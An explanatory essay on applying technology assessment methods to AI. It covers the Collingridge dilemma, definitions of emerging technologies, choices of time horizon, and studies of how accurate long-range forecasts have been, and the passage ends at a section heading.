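# Applying technology assessment methods to forecasting AI

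## What technology assessment is and the rules of thumb it uses

Technology assessment (TA) is the study of a technology's possible social, economic, legal and ethical consequences, done to inform decisions about it. Its main readers are legislators and officials who must decide whether to fund, regulate or buy a technology before its effects are clear. Emilio Daddario, the American congressman who championed TA, described it in 1967 as policy research meant to uncover desirable, undesirable and uncertain consequences, a statement included in the Congressional Research Service's 2020 report *The Office of Technology Assessment*. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit agency of Congress, now carries out assessments for it. GAO's *Technology Assessment Design Handbook* (2021) uses a broader definition that includes secondary, indirect and delayed effects on society, the environment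 and the economy.

### Assessment, forecasting and foresight

Daddario insisted that technology assessment "is not technological forecasting", although it uses prediction. Technological forecasting means estimating what a technology will be able to do, or how widely people will use it, by a given date. Foresight means exploring several possible futures to guide present choices, without claiming to predict which will happen.

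The motor car illustrates how forecasting, foresight and assessment differ. A forecaster in 1908 might have estimated how many cars would be on American roads in 1920. Someone doing foresight would have sketched several futures, perhaps one in which cars replaced trams and one in which they remained a hobby for the rich, and asked what a city should do in each. An assessor would have asked how cars would affect the air, the streets and accident law. In practice, an assessment nearly always includes a forecast, because the effects depend on how good and how common the technology becomes. If the forecast is badly wrong, the account of the effects will be too.

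Forecasters use a fairly settled set of methods, which the US National Research Council's *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (2010) sorts into expert judgement, trend extrapolation, models, and scenarios or simulations. The best-known way of collecting expert judgement is the Delphi method, which researchers at the RAND Corporation developed for the US Air Force. Over several rounds, experts anonymously answer a questionnaire, read a summary of everyone's answers and reasons, and may revise their own answers. The best-known extrapolation is Moore's law, which projects future computer performance from its past rate of improvement. Extrapolation works while the forces behind the trend persist, but the council's expert committee warned that it becomes unreliable when they change.

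### From the US Congress to the European parliaments

Technology assessment began in the United States in the 1960s. Kunkle (1995), in *New Challenge or the Past Revisited*, traces it to two concerns. The first was the environment, at a time of public disputes over supersonic airliners and anti-ballistic missiles. The second, which Kunkle thinks mattered more, was that Congress had to rely on the executive branch for technical advice about programmes the executive itself was proposing. A House subcommittee under Daddario began hearings on the problem in 1963, and he introduced a bill in 1970. When critics called the idea "technology arrestment", Daddario replied that he wanted to inform Congress, not to regulate every gadget.

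In the Technology Assessment Act of 1972, Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) to provide "early indications" of the probable good and bad effects of technology. The office produced about 750 assessments, background papers and other documents. It closed on September 29, 1995, after Congress withdrew its funding, according to the office's *The OTA Legacy*. Critics had complained that the office duplicated work and delivered reports late. A report generally took 18 months or longer, while AI capabilities can change a great deal within a year. Only committee chairmen, the office's congressional board and its director could start a study, and Kunkle concludes that OTA came to answer requests more than give early warning. GAO began doing technology assessments in 2002.

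Several European parliaments set up offices on the American model, and these formed a network in 1990. *Generative AI in Policy-Oriented Technology Assessment* (Jahnel, Nentwich and colleagues, 2025) describes how the German office works. Members of parliament propose topics, and a small cross-party group of members chooses among them by consensus. The office's staff consult outside experts and write a report with options for action. The same group comments on the draft and approves the final version, again by consensus. This process protects the office's neutrality but presumably slows its work.

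### The Collingridge dilemma

David Collingridge, a scholar of science and technology, described the central difficulty of technology assessment in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). To avoid a technology's harmful effects, people must know that the effects exist or are coming while they can still change the technology. Collingridge argued that this is rarely possible. Early on, people know too little about the harm to justify intervening. Later they know enough, but "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, 2018).

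*Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) recounts Collingridge's own example, the car. In 1908 engineers and lawmakers could easily have changed how cars were designed and used, but nobody could foresee the later problems of air pollution, leaded petrol and dependence on a fuel that runs out. Those problems are now obvious, but cars have become hard to change. Collingridge called the first situation the prediction horn of the dilemma and the second the control horn.

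Control gets harder for at least two reasons. Technologies come to depend on one another, so that changing one means changing many. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article on the dilemma, stresses the second reason, which is that people build their businesses and habits around a technology and then have an interest in keeping it.

Collingridge thought trying to improve prediction was hopeless and looked for ways to make technology easier to control. He advised preferring decisions that are easy to reverse, where mistakes show up quickly and cost little to correct. He also recommended keeping several technical options available so that a society never depends on just one.

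Croy has a good objection to this. Reversibility costs money, and whoever pays for it has to decide how much to buy. If nobody in 1908 could foresee air pollution from cars, nobody could estimate the cost of monitoring it or of failing to. So the remedy needs some of the foresight that Collingridge had ruled out. Croy answers that foresight comes in degrees. The electric car of 1990 was in some sense a new technology, yet people could forecast its consequences much better than people in 1908 could forecast those of the petrol car.

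In 1970 the economist Larry Ruff told Daddario's subcommittee that technology assessment was "conceptually impossible", because societies are too complex for anyone to trace even the past effects of a technology. He wanted Congress to rely on the market and charge polluters a fee. But Congress can't charge a fee until somebody has identified the pollutant, and by then the technology may be well entrenched, so Ruff's proposal leaves Congress with the control side of the dilemma.

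If Ruff was right about prediction, the timing of an assessment makes no difference, but if Croy was right, it matters a good deal. As people learn more about a technology's effects, they have less freedom to change it. There may be a period when assessors already know something useful and legislators can still act on it. No formula gives the dates of that period for a particular technology, so practitioners use rules of thumb.

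### Three rules of thumb

A forecast horizon is how far ahead in calendar time a forecast or assessment extends. Assessors are guessing if they look too far ahead, but too short a horizon leaves decision makers no time to act.

A readiness threshold is the maturity a technology must reach before anyone assesses, funds, buys or deploys it. The rationale is that an immature technology gives an assessor too little to examine and may never become usable.

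The third rule is to work through a list of assessment dimensions, which are the kinds of effect to judge a technology by, such as economic, ethical or legal. Assessors use the list so that they don't consider only the effects that interest them. Congress included an early list in the 1972 Act, covering physical, biological, economic, social and political effects.

GAO's stated purposes for its assessments today cover all three concerns. They include highlighting short-, medium- and long-term effects, describing a technology's relative maturity, and exploring ethical, legal and social questions. GAO sets neither a number of years nor a minimum maturity in that statement, so each team has to decide much for itself.

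### Some AI vocabulary

An AI model is a computer program that developers train rather than write rule by rule. They feed it a large body of data and adjust its internal numbers until its outputs fit the patterns in that data. A text model of the kind Jahnel and colleagues describe takes a request, called a prompt, and builds its answer one word or part of a word at a time, using statistical patterns from its training text.

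A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring method, which developers and outside testers use to compare models. A high score is evidence of how well a model does those tasks under the test conditions. An assessor needs other evidence to judge whether the model would do as well in a hospital or a tax office.

An AI agent is a system in which a model carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a program that runs code. Each step builds on the result of the previous one. The same model can therefore be more capable in a well-built agent than as a chatbot.

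A general-purpose model is one that people can use for many tasks, such as translating, programming and summarising reports, without building a new model for each. Jahnel and colleagues point out that developers can also build such models into many other systems and applications. This range of uses complicates assessment from the start, because developers release a general-purpose model before anyone knows most of what people will do with it. The assessor also has to decide whether to study the model, an agent built on it, or one particular product.

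### When a rule transfers to AI

Assessors developed their rules on technologies such as aircraft, power stations and drugs, and it isn't obvious that the rules work for AI. A rule transfers if its rationale still holds for AI, different assessors can apply it consistently, and forecasts made with it have been reasonably accurate.

A rule's rationale is the reason for expecting it to help. For example, a readiness threshold makes sense if a technology matures in recognisable stages and does not change into something else soon after the assessor examines it. If that reason no longer holds, assessors may keep applying the rule uniformly and all be wrong.

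Consistency means that two competent assessors with the same evidence arrive at roughly the same horizon, level of maturity or list of effects. Consistent assessments can still be inaccurate, but if the result depends on who applied the rule, nobody can learn much from the rule's successes and failures.

The last condition concerns the track record, and there is some disagreement about what makes one good. The National Research Council committee judged a forecast by whether it leads to better decisions than people would have made without it, and considered this a better measure than accuracy. That is a fair standard for whoever commissioned the forecast, but it is very hard to check because nobody observes the decisions people would otherwise have made. A useful warning can also turn out false because it prompted people to prevent the harm. Accuracy is easier to check, so it is the natural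 place to start, with evidence about decisions added where somebody recorded it.

The same three conditions can apply to technologies other than AI. Daddario's 1967 statement contains an early rule about time horizons, that assessors should concentrate on short-term, measurable consequences they can predict "with a useful degree of probability". Suppose someone had applied this rule to the car at the start of the twentieth century.

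Daddario reasoned that direct effects are easy to spot, while later ones have many causes and are hard to attribute to a single technology. The car fits this well. Its most direct effect was to replace the horse, and *The Car Culture* (Flink, 1975) reports that by 1903 people commonly believed this would happen soon. Leaded petrol and air pollution were much less direct effects, and if Collingridge is right, nobody could have predicted them even in 1908.

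The rule does badly on consistency because it doesn't specify how many years "short-term" covers. Americans had about 8,000 registered motor vehicles in 1900 and almost 500,000 by 1910. An assessor in 1900 who took "short-term" to mean two or three years would have studied a luxury for enthusiasts, while one who took it to mean ten would have studied something close to a mass market and had far more to say about roads and accidents.

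The rule's record is mixed. The prediction about the horse came true, but this is only slight evidence for the rule, because it is a single prediction, "soon" is not a date, and it is easy to pick out a correct belief afterwards from everything people were saying in 1903. The rule also did not cover the harms that later caused most concern. A stated number of years would have settled the difference between the two assessors, but it would not have led them to consider leaded petrol, and probably no rule about how far ahead to look could have. A list of dimensions that included public health might at least have led somebody to ask about the exhaust.

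## What counts as an emerging or an existing technology

Assessors have to decide whether a technology is emerging or existing before they apply any rule of thumb, because they can study the real products, users and accidents of an existing technology but have to forecast at least some of these for an emerging one. Brey, King and colleagues (2021), in *Generalised methodology for ethical assessment of emerging technologies*, say that mature technologies need no foresight analysis, so an assessor who wrongly treats a fast-changing technology as mature might skip that analysis.

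An emerging technology is past the purely conceptual stage, but its forms, uses and effects are not yet settled. An existing technology is already in regular use, with known products and observable effects. A technology can meet both definitions if people use it every day while its form and effects are still changing, as with language models, the text models behind chatbots. Researchers have defined the two categories in several other ways, but most of those definitions don't clearly classify language models either.

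### Five working definitions

The condition about the conceptual stage comes from *What Does the Future Hold?* (Stahl 2011), a paper from ETICA, a European research project on the ethics of new information technologies. Stahl counted a technology as emerging if it could gain social relevance within the next 10 to 15 years, had moved beyond the purely conceptual stage and was still in flux. He conceded that most of the technologies on the project's list already had some social presence, so "gain social relevance" must mean gaining more of it, and the definition is looser than it first appears.

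In *Ethics of Emerging Technology*, the philosopher Philip Brey (2017) used the term "emerging technology" more strictly, only for technologies that are still largely or wholly in research and development and have led to few products, if any. He contrasted these with entrenched technologies, such as radio, antibiotics and information technology. Entrenched technologies have widely used products and known effects, and their new products bring only incremental improvements.

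Brey was also the lead author of the 2021 methodology from SIENNA, a European project on the ethics of AI and robotics, human genomics and human enhancement. Its general definition is close to his earlier one, and AI is among its examples of emerging technologies. But in a later chapter Brey and colleagues add that an emerging technology must at least have reached the prototyping of commercially deployable applications. This condition fits poorly with the general definition, which covers research and development, because much research has no such prototype. The condition appears in advice on literature searches, as a reason to read trade magazines and patent applications as well as academic journals, so it may have been more a remark about where to look than a considered definition. Still, anyone who applied it would exclude a good deal of laboratory work that Brey included in 2017.

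In the later European project TechEthos, Porcari, Buceti and colleagues (2022, *Ethical and social impacts-driven horizon scanning of new and emerging technologies*) counted a technology as emerging only if they expected developers to complete and deploy it in the next 5 to 10 years. It also had to perform a new function, or perform an old one significantly better than the technology in common use.

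Rotolo, Hicks and Martin (2015), in *What Is an Emerging Technology?*, tried to bring some order to the literature. They started from 2,201 publications with the term or a variant of it in the title, and arrived at 12 studies that defined it. From these they drew five attributes:

- radical novelty, meaning that the technology achieves its purpose by a different basic principle from earlier ones, or is new to the field where people now use it
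- relatively fast growth, for example in researchers, funding, patents or products
- coherence, meaning that the technology has an identity of its own and a community of experts that lasts
- prominent impact on the economy or society, or on one part of it
- uncertainty and ambiguity

Uncertainty here means that people cannot say how probable the outcomes are. Ambiguity means that they do not know all the possible outcomes, or that different groups disagree about what the technology is for.

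Nine of the 12 studies included prominent impact, seven included uncertainty, and two included novelty. The main impact of an emerging technology lies in the future, so nobody can observe prominent impact when they apply the label. Researchers also adapt the list of attributes to suit their purposes. *Detecting Emerging Technologies in Artificial Intelligence Scientific Ecosystem Using an Indicator-based Model* (2022), which looks for emerging technologies within AI, cites a study of research topics that replaced prominent impact with scientific impact. A technique could meet that version of the definition even if only a few laboratories used it.

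### Date, maturity and uncertainty

These definitions mix three tests. The date test is based on when a technology will be deployed or affect society, the maturity test on how far it has been developed, and the uncertainty test on how much about it is still unsettled.

| Definition | Date | Maturity | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stahl (ETICA) | Social relevance within 10 to 15 years | Early stage, but past the purely conceptual | Forms, capabilities, constraints and uses in flux |
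| Brey (2017) | Large impact expected, no date | Largely or wholly in research and development, with few or no products | No separate condition |
| Brey and colleagues (SIENNA) | No date | Few products, if any, in large-scale use; in one passage, at least commercial prototypes | No separate condition |
| Porcari and colleagues (TechEthos) | Development and deployment in 5 to 10 years | No separate condition | No separate condition |
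| Rotolo and colleagues | Main impact still to come, no date | Fast growth and a lasting identity | Unknown probabilities and outcomes |

For many technologies, the choice of test makes little difference. A drug in early trials is years from the market, has no product, and may have effects that nobody has yet seen. All three have changed together by the time doctors prescribe it routinely. Rotolo and colleagues similarly describe emergence as a passage through three phases. In pre-emergence, novelty and uncertainty are high, while growth, coherence and impact are low. During emergence, all five change rapidly. In post-emergence, growth and impact level off or decline, the technology is no longer novel, and people may be able to estimate the probabilities of outcomes.

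These curves are a stylised illustration and were not fitted to data. They depend on uncertainty falling as use grows, which is doubtful for AI.

### Language models, agents and expert systems

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue a text in fairly fluent paragraphs. It held back the largest version until November, citing the risk of misuse. As a text generator, GPT-2 was clearly emerging by Brey's 2017 definition, since it was research with hardly any products. It is debatable whether it was developed enough to meet SIENNA's prototype condition. In October 2019 Google began using another language model, BERT, to interpret queries in its search engine. In that role language models were already in use on a very large scale, so they were too mature to count as emerging under either definition.

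The date test gives an odd result for 2019 as well. A forecaster using the TechEthos definition that year would have looked for technologies likely to be deployed between 2024 and 2029, but the public took up chatbots at the end of 2022. Chatbots arrived too soon to have been an emerging technology in 2019 if "5 to 10 years" is a window, but they qualify if ten years is only the outer limit. The wording allows both readings, so careful assessors could easily disagree.

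By 2023 the maturity and uncertainty tests gave different results for ChatGPT. In *The ethics of ChatGPT*, Stahl and Eke (2023) called OpenAI's chatbot an emerging technology and assessed it with methods that Stahl, Brey and others had devised for such technologies. When the article appeared that September, nine months after ChatGPT's release, the label was wrong by the maturity test, because the chatbot was already a finished product in large-scale use. The uncertainty test supports the label, since teachers, employers and legislators were still finding out what people would do with chatbots and what harm might follow. Calling ChatGPT emerging was presumably also more useful than calling it existing, because it led Stahl and Eke to look for effects that had not yet appeared.

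In late 2026 language models are ordinary products that people use at work and at school. Assessors can observe many of their effects, so by date and maturity they are an existing technology. However, they do not meet Brey's condition that new products of an entrenched technology bring only incremental improvements. Developers replace their models within months, and a new model can sometimes do work that the old one could not do at all. Brey's scheme has no category for a technology that is widely used and still changing radically. It probably did not need one for radio or antibiotics, because the big changes in the basic technology came before mass use.

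Brey required an emerging technology to employ new concepts and methods, so that nobody can subsume it under an existing one. A sceptic could say that AI agents fail this test because they are only language models with some tools attached. However, a new combination of parts can matter as much as a new part. Rotolo and colleagues give the example of the smartphone, which required no major scientific advance because most of its components already existed. They also accept that one analyst may see an emerging technology where another sees a natural extension of an old one. More evidence about agents would not settle that disagreement, because it is about how to divide up technologies.

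The answer on the other tests depends on what the agent does. Programmers already use coding agents in their daily work. An agent that decides benefit claims would be much less settled, even if it ran on the same model, because officials would still have to work out who checks its decisions and who answers for its mistakes.

Expert systems are an existing technology by date, maturity and uncertainty. They are programs that apply if-then rules, which their builders write down from the knowledge of human specialists. Companies were using them in the 1980s, for instance to configure orders for computers. Yet in 2022 Porcari and colleagues included "rules-based AI systems", the broader class to which expert systems belong, in a family of emerging technologies. The class was included because of the other technologies it was grouped with, and the technique itself need not have changed.

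### Technology, product and application

Part of the confusion comes from using one name for a technique, the things people make with it and the ways they use those things. In *Anticipatory Ethics for Emerging Technologies*, Brey (2012) separated these into three levels, which the SIENNA project adopted. The technology level covers the field and its basic techniques. The product level, which Brey originally called the artefact level, covers the devices, programs and standard procedures that developers make with those techniques. The application level covers how particular people use a product for a particular purpose in a particular setting.

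For language models, the technology level includes the methods for training a model on text. A chatbot is a product, and a hospital's use of that chatbot to summarise patients' notes is an application. Each level raises different questions. One might ask at the technology level whether models trained this way will always make some things up, and at the application level whether a tired doctor will notice made-up details in a summary.

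The levels also help explain Stahl's 2011 point that a technology may emerge in one context while it is well established in another. He reasoned that how people use a technology partly determines what it is, so the same device can become a different technology when different people use it. Wireless communication is an example, which Rotolo and colleagues take from earlier work on innovation. It began as laboratory equipment for measuring electromagnetic waves. Later it connected lighthouses that telegraph wires could not reach, then carried voices and broadcasts, and eventually data. It was radically new in each new setting, though the basic technology was old.

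The distinction between emerging and existing technologies is easier to apply to particular uses of AI. Whether language models are emerging has no good answer, but their use to translate web pages is not emerging, and their use in asylum interviews might well be. The two uses may share a model, but an assessor would find years of ordinary experience with translation and perhaps a few trials in asylum interviews.

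It does not make the distinction fully workable, partly because a general-purpose model does not stay on one level. Brey and colleagues acknowledge a grey area between techniques and products, and suggest that a method becomes a product once somebody has standardised it for non-specialists. In their AI example, convolutional neural networks, a type of model often used to analyse images, are a technique, while a software library that builds such networks to a user's specification is a product. A language model is a product to the person who types questions into it, but closer to a technique for a company that adapts it to read contracts. Brey noted in 2012 that the levels can blend into each other. In his cases, such as fuel cells, they blend because one type of device defines the technology, whereas with a general-purpose model they blend because so many different products are built from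 it.

Replacing the model behind an application creates a more serious difficulty. Suppose a tax office has used a chatbot for two years to answer questions from the public, and its staff know which questions it gets wrong. The supplier then installs a new model. The office, purpose and screen are the same, so at the application level the chatbot looks like an existing technology. But staff know only the old model's mistakes, and the new one may fail on different questions, or staff may start relying on it for harder ones. An established use is therefore a weaker guide to next year's product for AI than for cars or radios, and a single replacement can affect thousands of applications at once.

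There are also too many applications to examine them all. For digital technologies, Brey and colleagues suggest considering a large number of domains, such as health care, law enforcement and the home, and concentrating on those that seem to raise the most ethical issues. That is sensible, but an assessor who picks translation and one who picks policing will give different accounts of how settled the technology is.

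For AI, the label "emerging" or "existing" should apply to a particular use in a particular setting, with a named model and a date. Existing technologies can still need foresight. In the tax office, the use is established, but an assessor still has to forecast the next model.

### How finely to divide AI

Assessors also have to choose a granularity, which is how broad each entry on a list of technologies should be. This is separate from the choice of level, which distinguishes a technique from its products and uses. One assessor may enter "artificial intelligence" as a single technology, while another enters machine learning, speech recognition and expert systems separately. Porcari and colleagues compared 32 earlier studies and found that some treated machine learning and deep learning (a type of machine learning that uses many-layered networks) as separate technologies, while others put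 everything under AI. This made the studies hard to compare.

If an assessment treats AI as a single technology, it can reasonably be classed as either emerging or existing, because some part of the field is always new and some part has been in use for decades. Rotolo and colleagues warned about such general labels, citing nanotechnology and synthetic biology, because the technologies under one label may differ in their difficulties, uses and uncertainties. In 2017, Brey classed information technology as entrenched, but he classed personal robots and the Internet of Things (everyday objects connected to a network) as emerging, even though both rely on information technology. If he had used only the broad category, neither would have counted as emerging.

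TechEthos is the clearest example of how the granularity of categories determines what an assessor sees. The team grouped about 150 technologies into 35 families, then cut these to 16 and finally to three. "Artificial intelligence" was one of the 35, but the team dropped it, mainly because other projects, including SIENNA, had already produced ethical guidance on AI. Its absence from the shorter list is therefore not evidence that anyone considered it mature. Chatbots, speech recognition and language processing remained as parts of another family, "cognitive and behavioural technologies", along with the rule-based systems.

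Language processing came under "digital extended reality" in the final list of three. ALLEA's *Questions, Not Answers, Are Better Suited to Start a Reflection*, an interview with the lead author of a later TechEthos report, describes that family as covering both language processing and visual extended reality, such as virtual reality. A legislator who wanted to know about chatbots would have had to look under a heading that suggests virtual reality headsets. Porcari and colleagues submitted their report in February 2022, nine months before the release of ChatGPT.

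Broad families also hide differences in timing. In its fact sheets, the TechEthos team estimated how long each family would take to reach the mass market. A family could get the shortest estimate, one to three years, if at least one of its technologies was on the market or close to it, even if the others were further away. That estimate is also hard to reconcile with the project's definition of emerging technologies as 5 to 10 years from deployment.

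Finer entries avoid some of this, but assessors find it hard to divide technologies consistently. After a pilot on three documents showed that they needed a common method, the ETICA researchers designed a standard form for recording technologies, applications and artefacts, and checked one another's work. Stahl reports that they identified the main items in similar ways, but still disagreed about what belonged in which category and worked at different levels of detail. They recorded 107 technologies and 70 applications from 27 documents and merged them into 11 broad entries, which included artificial intelligence but had no separate entry for language processing.

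An entry can also be too narrow. A 2019 list with an entry for GPT-2 would have been out of date within about a year, when OpenAI announced a much more capable successor. An entry for "language models" would have lasted, and it would have been specific enough for an assessor to ask who might use them and for what. But choosing language models over other branches of AI in 2019 would itself have required a forecast.

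## Time horizons and the accuracy of long-range forecasts

After choosing a technology to study, assessors must decide how many years ahead to look. Current horizons range from 18 months to several decades. The longer ones are worth using only if forecasts that far ahead are reasonably accurate, and a few researchers have tested this by checking old forecasts.

### Horizons in use

Brey and colleagues advise assessors to start by setting a rough time period, such as 5, 10, 20 or 50 years, or no limit at all. They chose 20 years for SIENNA. They add that how far ahead anyone can plausibly look depends partly on the technology, and that assessors may not know this until they have reviewed the state of the art, so the first choice is provisional.

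The National Research Council committee defined short-term forecasts as those covering the next 5 years, medium-term as 5 to 10 years, and long-term as more than 10 years. It thought the right period depends on the technology and on how far ahead the decision maker plans. Decisions about software may move much faster than decisions about agricultural genetics, because software products take less time to develop and have shorter lives.

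Porcari and colleagues compared 32 studies for TechEthos and found that companies tend to look a few years ahead and public bodies several decades. The table gives some of the horizons they recorded, along with those of TechEthos and SIENNA.

| Who | Kind of body | Horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | Consulting firm | 18 to 24 months |
| Airi | Italian association for industrial research | 1 to 3 years |
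| World Economic Forum | International organisation | 3 to 5 years |
| PwC | Consulting firm | 5 years |
| TechEthos | European research project | 5 to 10 years |
| Lux Research | Research firm | 10 years |
| SIENNA | European research project | 20 years |
| National Intelligence Council | US government | 20 years |
| Ministry of Defence | UK government | 30 years |
| McKinsey | Consulting firm | "Next few decades" |

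McKinsey is an obvious exception to the pattern.

Porcari and colleagues judged that a list of technologies for the next 20 years differs from a list for the next three, but not radically. They explained that even people with a long horizon reason mostly about technologies that already exist. The same list may include 5G networks, which customers could already buy, and data storage in DNA, which was still at an early stage of research. *MIT Technology Review* included natural language processing in its annual list of breakthroughs in 2001, and Porcari and colleagues noted that it was still a candidate 20 years later.

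This judgement is qualitative but plausible, since a panel of experts can only list what somebody has already thought of. If it is right, an official who asks for a 30-year list to avoid surprises will mostly get today's technologies with later dates.

A long-range forecast can need revising soon after it is published. The website TechStartups published its top ten technologies for the next decade in January 2020 and revised the list that same year because "a lot has changed since then". Porcari and colleagues reasonably asked why anyone should rely on a ten-year guide that may be out of date within months.

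For their own project, they preferred technologies likely to have effects in the short to medium term. Judgements about these effects should be more reliable, because more information is available about the technologies and the people affected are more likely to have heard of them.

### Why a horizon has two limits

An assessment can change what happens only if someone has time to act on it, so its time horizon must cover at least the time needed to complete the assessment, reach a decision and carry it out.

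Armies need unusually long-range forecasts, whereas most business forecasts cover one to five years. Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, report that a major American weapons programme takes about two decades from concept to first operational use. The underlying research often takes another ten years or more. An army that looked only five years ahead would learn of a rival's new weapon much too late to develop a response.

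Present knowledge sets the upper limit on how far ahead an assessment can usefully forecast. An assessment is informative only if that knowledge lets assessors judge some futures more likely than others. Existing products, research programmes, investments and physical limits all help with this, but they help less with each further year. Eventually, assessors would write much the same report whatever the present evidence was.

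A forecasting horizon is usable if it is longer than the time needed to act and short enough that present knowledge still narrows the range of likely outcomes. Suppose a ministry needs six years to pass a law and set up an inspectorate, and experts can make useful forecasts up to ten years ahead. Any horizon between six and ten years would do. If the experts can see only four years ahead, no horizon meets both conditions, and the ministry faces the Collingridge dilemma, which looking further ahead would not solve. It could prepare to act faster, for example by obtaining legal powers in advance, or it could plan for several possible futures instead of relying on a forecast.

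Both the lower and upper limits on a forecast's time horizon depend on more than the technology. A school that can change its rules next term needs a much shorter horizon than a government that has to train teachers, even if both are worried about the same chatbot. The upper limit depends on the question and who is answering it. For example, Brey and colleagues blame the over-optimistic dates for self-driving cars in the 2010s on forecasters who studied the cars and neglected roads and regulation.

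### The dispute over remote possibilities

Some assessors deliberately look past the upper limit, because a technology's most important effects may be far in the future. The philosopher Alfred Nordmann attacked this practice in the ethics of nanotechnology and human enhancement. His paper *If and Then* (2007) describes statements that begin with a possible technology and end with a consequence that demands attention now. By the second half of such a statement, a technology that was merely possible is treated as inevitable.

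His clearest example is about ageing. It is legitimate to say that if people could ever conquer ageing, they would have to ask whether withholding the treatment amounts to murder. He objects to the version in which anyone who doubts that research can achieve this within a relevant time is already complicit in murder. That version implies a duty to support the research without addressing the doubt about the technology.

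Nordmann considered this a sleight of hand. He argued that ethical concern is scarce, and that people should not waste it on incredible futures while present developments need attention. He also found some of the questions unintelligible, but that objection applies mainly to visions of radically altered human beings and hardly at all to forecasts about ordinary products.

He was also suspicious of charts that extend Moore's law from computer chips to all technology. The chip industry used the law as a roadmap, which helped make the forecast come true. Its accuracy for chips is therefore no reason to expect the same rate of progress elsewhere.

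Grunwald, a philosopher of technology, observed that if the diagnosis is correct, large parts of the ethics of nanotechnology are misguided.

One reply is that an unlikely event can still deserve attention if it would be bad enough. Brey and colleagues accordingly tell assessors to weigh probability against ethical importance. They give less weight to an issue that is almost certain to arise but will affect one person than to an issue that has a small chance of arising but would affect the whole human race.

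That is a good objection to ignoring everything improbable, but it requires at least a rough probability, and nobody has a sound one past the upper limit. If the imagined stakes are high enough, almost any invented probability will make the remote case look more important than present harms. The objection therefore works best where there is some evidence about whether the technology is feasible, and it does not refute Nordmann's demand for such evidence.

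*Dirty Hands, Speculative Minds, and Smart Machines*, which draws on environmental ethics and looks mainly at computing, offers a different defence of speculation. It argues that speculation can reveal values people would otherwise overlook, help them reframe an issue, and raise questions nobody would otherwise ask. These benefits do not depend on the imagined future being likely. The argument therefore supports using remote scenarios to find questions, which is a reasonable use of foresight, but it does not support a forecast.

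Nordmann's alternatives also have drawbacks. One, which he called patience, is to enter a debate only when a particular issue arises. He thought this approach had served reproductive medicine well, with ethicists following closely behind each new technique. Patience works if people can still correct a technology at that stage. Otherwise, they face the control problem in Collingridge's dilemma, that a technology's effects become clear only once it is hard to change.

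The claim that speculative work takes scarce attention from present problems is partly empirical, so settling it requires evidence as well as argument. The claim is strong if the same ethicists and money would otherwise go to present problems, but weak if speculative work attracts people who would not have studied those problems anyway.

One of Nordmann's examples was the claim that if machines gain ever greater agency, criminal codes must change to hold machines responsible. AI agents now carry out long tasks with little supervision, so the first half of the claim was less remote than it seemed in 2007. But the second half drew attention away from the urgent question of which person or company is responsible for an agent's mistakes.

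Nordmann objected to only some conditional statements about the future. He accepted the warning that the Netherlands will be under water within decades if global warming continues, because it leads people to ask whether the trend will continue and what they can do about it. An assessor can treat remote uses of AI the same way, by first examining the evidence for the condition and then keeping the "if" in the conclusion.

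### What happened to old forecasts

Kott and Perconti, both of the US Army Research Laboratory, carried out one of the few studies of forecasts more than 20 years ahead. They searched for works published between 1990 and 2000 that described military technology in 2020, and used five sets of forecasts, including a magazine article, a think-tank report and a thriller by an army intelligence officer. They extracted 81 statements, such as a prediction that armies would use a robotic ground vehicle as a scout. They left out anything too vague to check and removed the forecasters' caveats, so that "possible if research succeeds" became "will be available".

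Ten senior Army scientists then scored the statements in their own fields from 0 (not true at all) to 1 (entirely true), and each statement received at least four scores. A technology counted as available if anyone in the world was selling it, was using it even experimentally, or had built a complete system and qualified it through tests (level 8 of 9 on the technology readiness scale). Where the experts disagreed, Kott and Perconti chose the prevailing score, giving special weight to specialists and to clear published evidence.

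The average score was 0.76. Forecasts about information technologies, such as sensors, electronic warfare and command systems, averaged 0.87, while forecasts about weapons, vehicles and protection averaged 0.65. The gap is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.004 if half-true forecasts count as valid, and 0.035 if they do not).

These numbers are impressive for such long horizons, but the scoring was generous. A technology that arrived 15 years early counted as a success. Kott and Perconti also did not count the technologies that forecasters had missed, so a forecaster who made only safe predictions would have scored very well. They considered this omission a far more serious limitation than the subjectivity of the scores. The 0.76 is also hard to judge without knowing how a moderately informed guesser would have scored.

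Direct-fire weapons had the worst score of any category, 0.50, partly because some of the predictions contradicted each other. One forecaster predicted that there would be no laser weapons on ground or air platforms, while two others predicted an airborne laser able to destroy aircraft. Another pair of predictions, about electromagnetic guns, also conflicted. At least two of the category's nine statements therefore had to be wrong, which limited its average to about 0.78. But two unavoidable misses out of 43 explain little of the overall gap between physical and information technologies.

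Fye and colleagues (2013) obtained much lower figures, which Kott and Perconti summarise. Fye and colleagues counted a forecast as successful if the event happened within 30% of the forecast horizon on either side of the predicted year. By this standard, 38 to 39% of forecasts up to ten years ahead succeeded, but only 14% of those 11 or more years ahead. Fye and colleagues excluded horizons above 20 years as outliers.

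The 0.76 and 14% figures come from different scoring rules, so they do not show that military forecasters are five times better than others. Suppose somebody in 2000 predicted a device for 2020 and it arrived in 2005. Kott and Perconti would count the forecast as correct because the device existed by 2020. Fye and colleagues would count it as wrong because the device did not arrive between 2014 and 2026. Their rule is much harder to satisfy because the forecaster has to get the date roughly right. It also allows more years of error for longer forecasts, yet accuracy still fell sharply for forecasts of more than ten years.

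Albright (2002) reviewed forecasts that Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener made in 1967 for the year 2000. According to Kott and Perconti's summary, a forecast counted as successful if a reviewer judged it correct in hindsight. About 80% of the forecasts on computers and communication met this standard, compared with less than about 50% in every other field.

A smaller study of mental health care found 13 of 18 predictions correct after 30 years. Half the predictions were that something would happen and half that it would not. Tossing a coin would do at least that well about one time in twenty, so the result is encouraging but weak evidence.

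Both studies that compared fields found that forecasters did better on computing and information than on other technologies. Albright attributed this to the sustained trends of rising capability and falling cost that computers and communication already showed in 1967, which forecasters could extend. Nordmann's remark about the chip industry's roadmap suggests another reason, that companies were working to a shared timetable. In either case the advantage comes from a steady trend, so it might not extend to a new kind of computing without one. The finding about computing in general also does not establish that forecasts about AI were as accurate.

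### How error grows with distance

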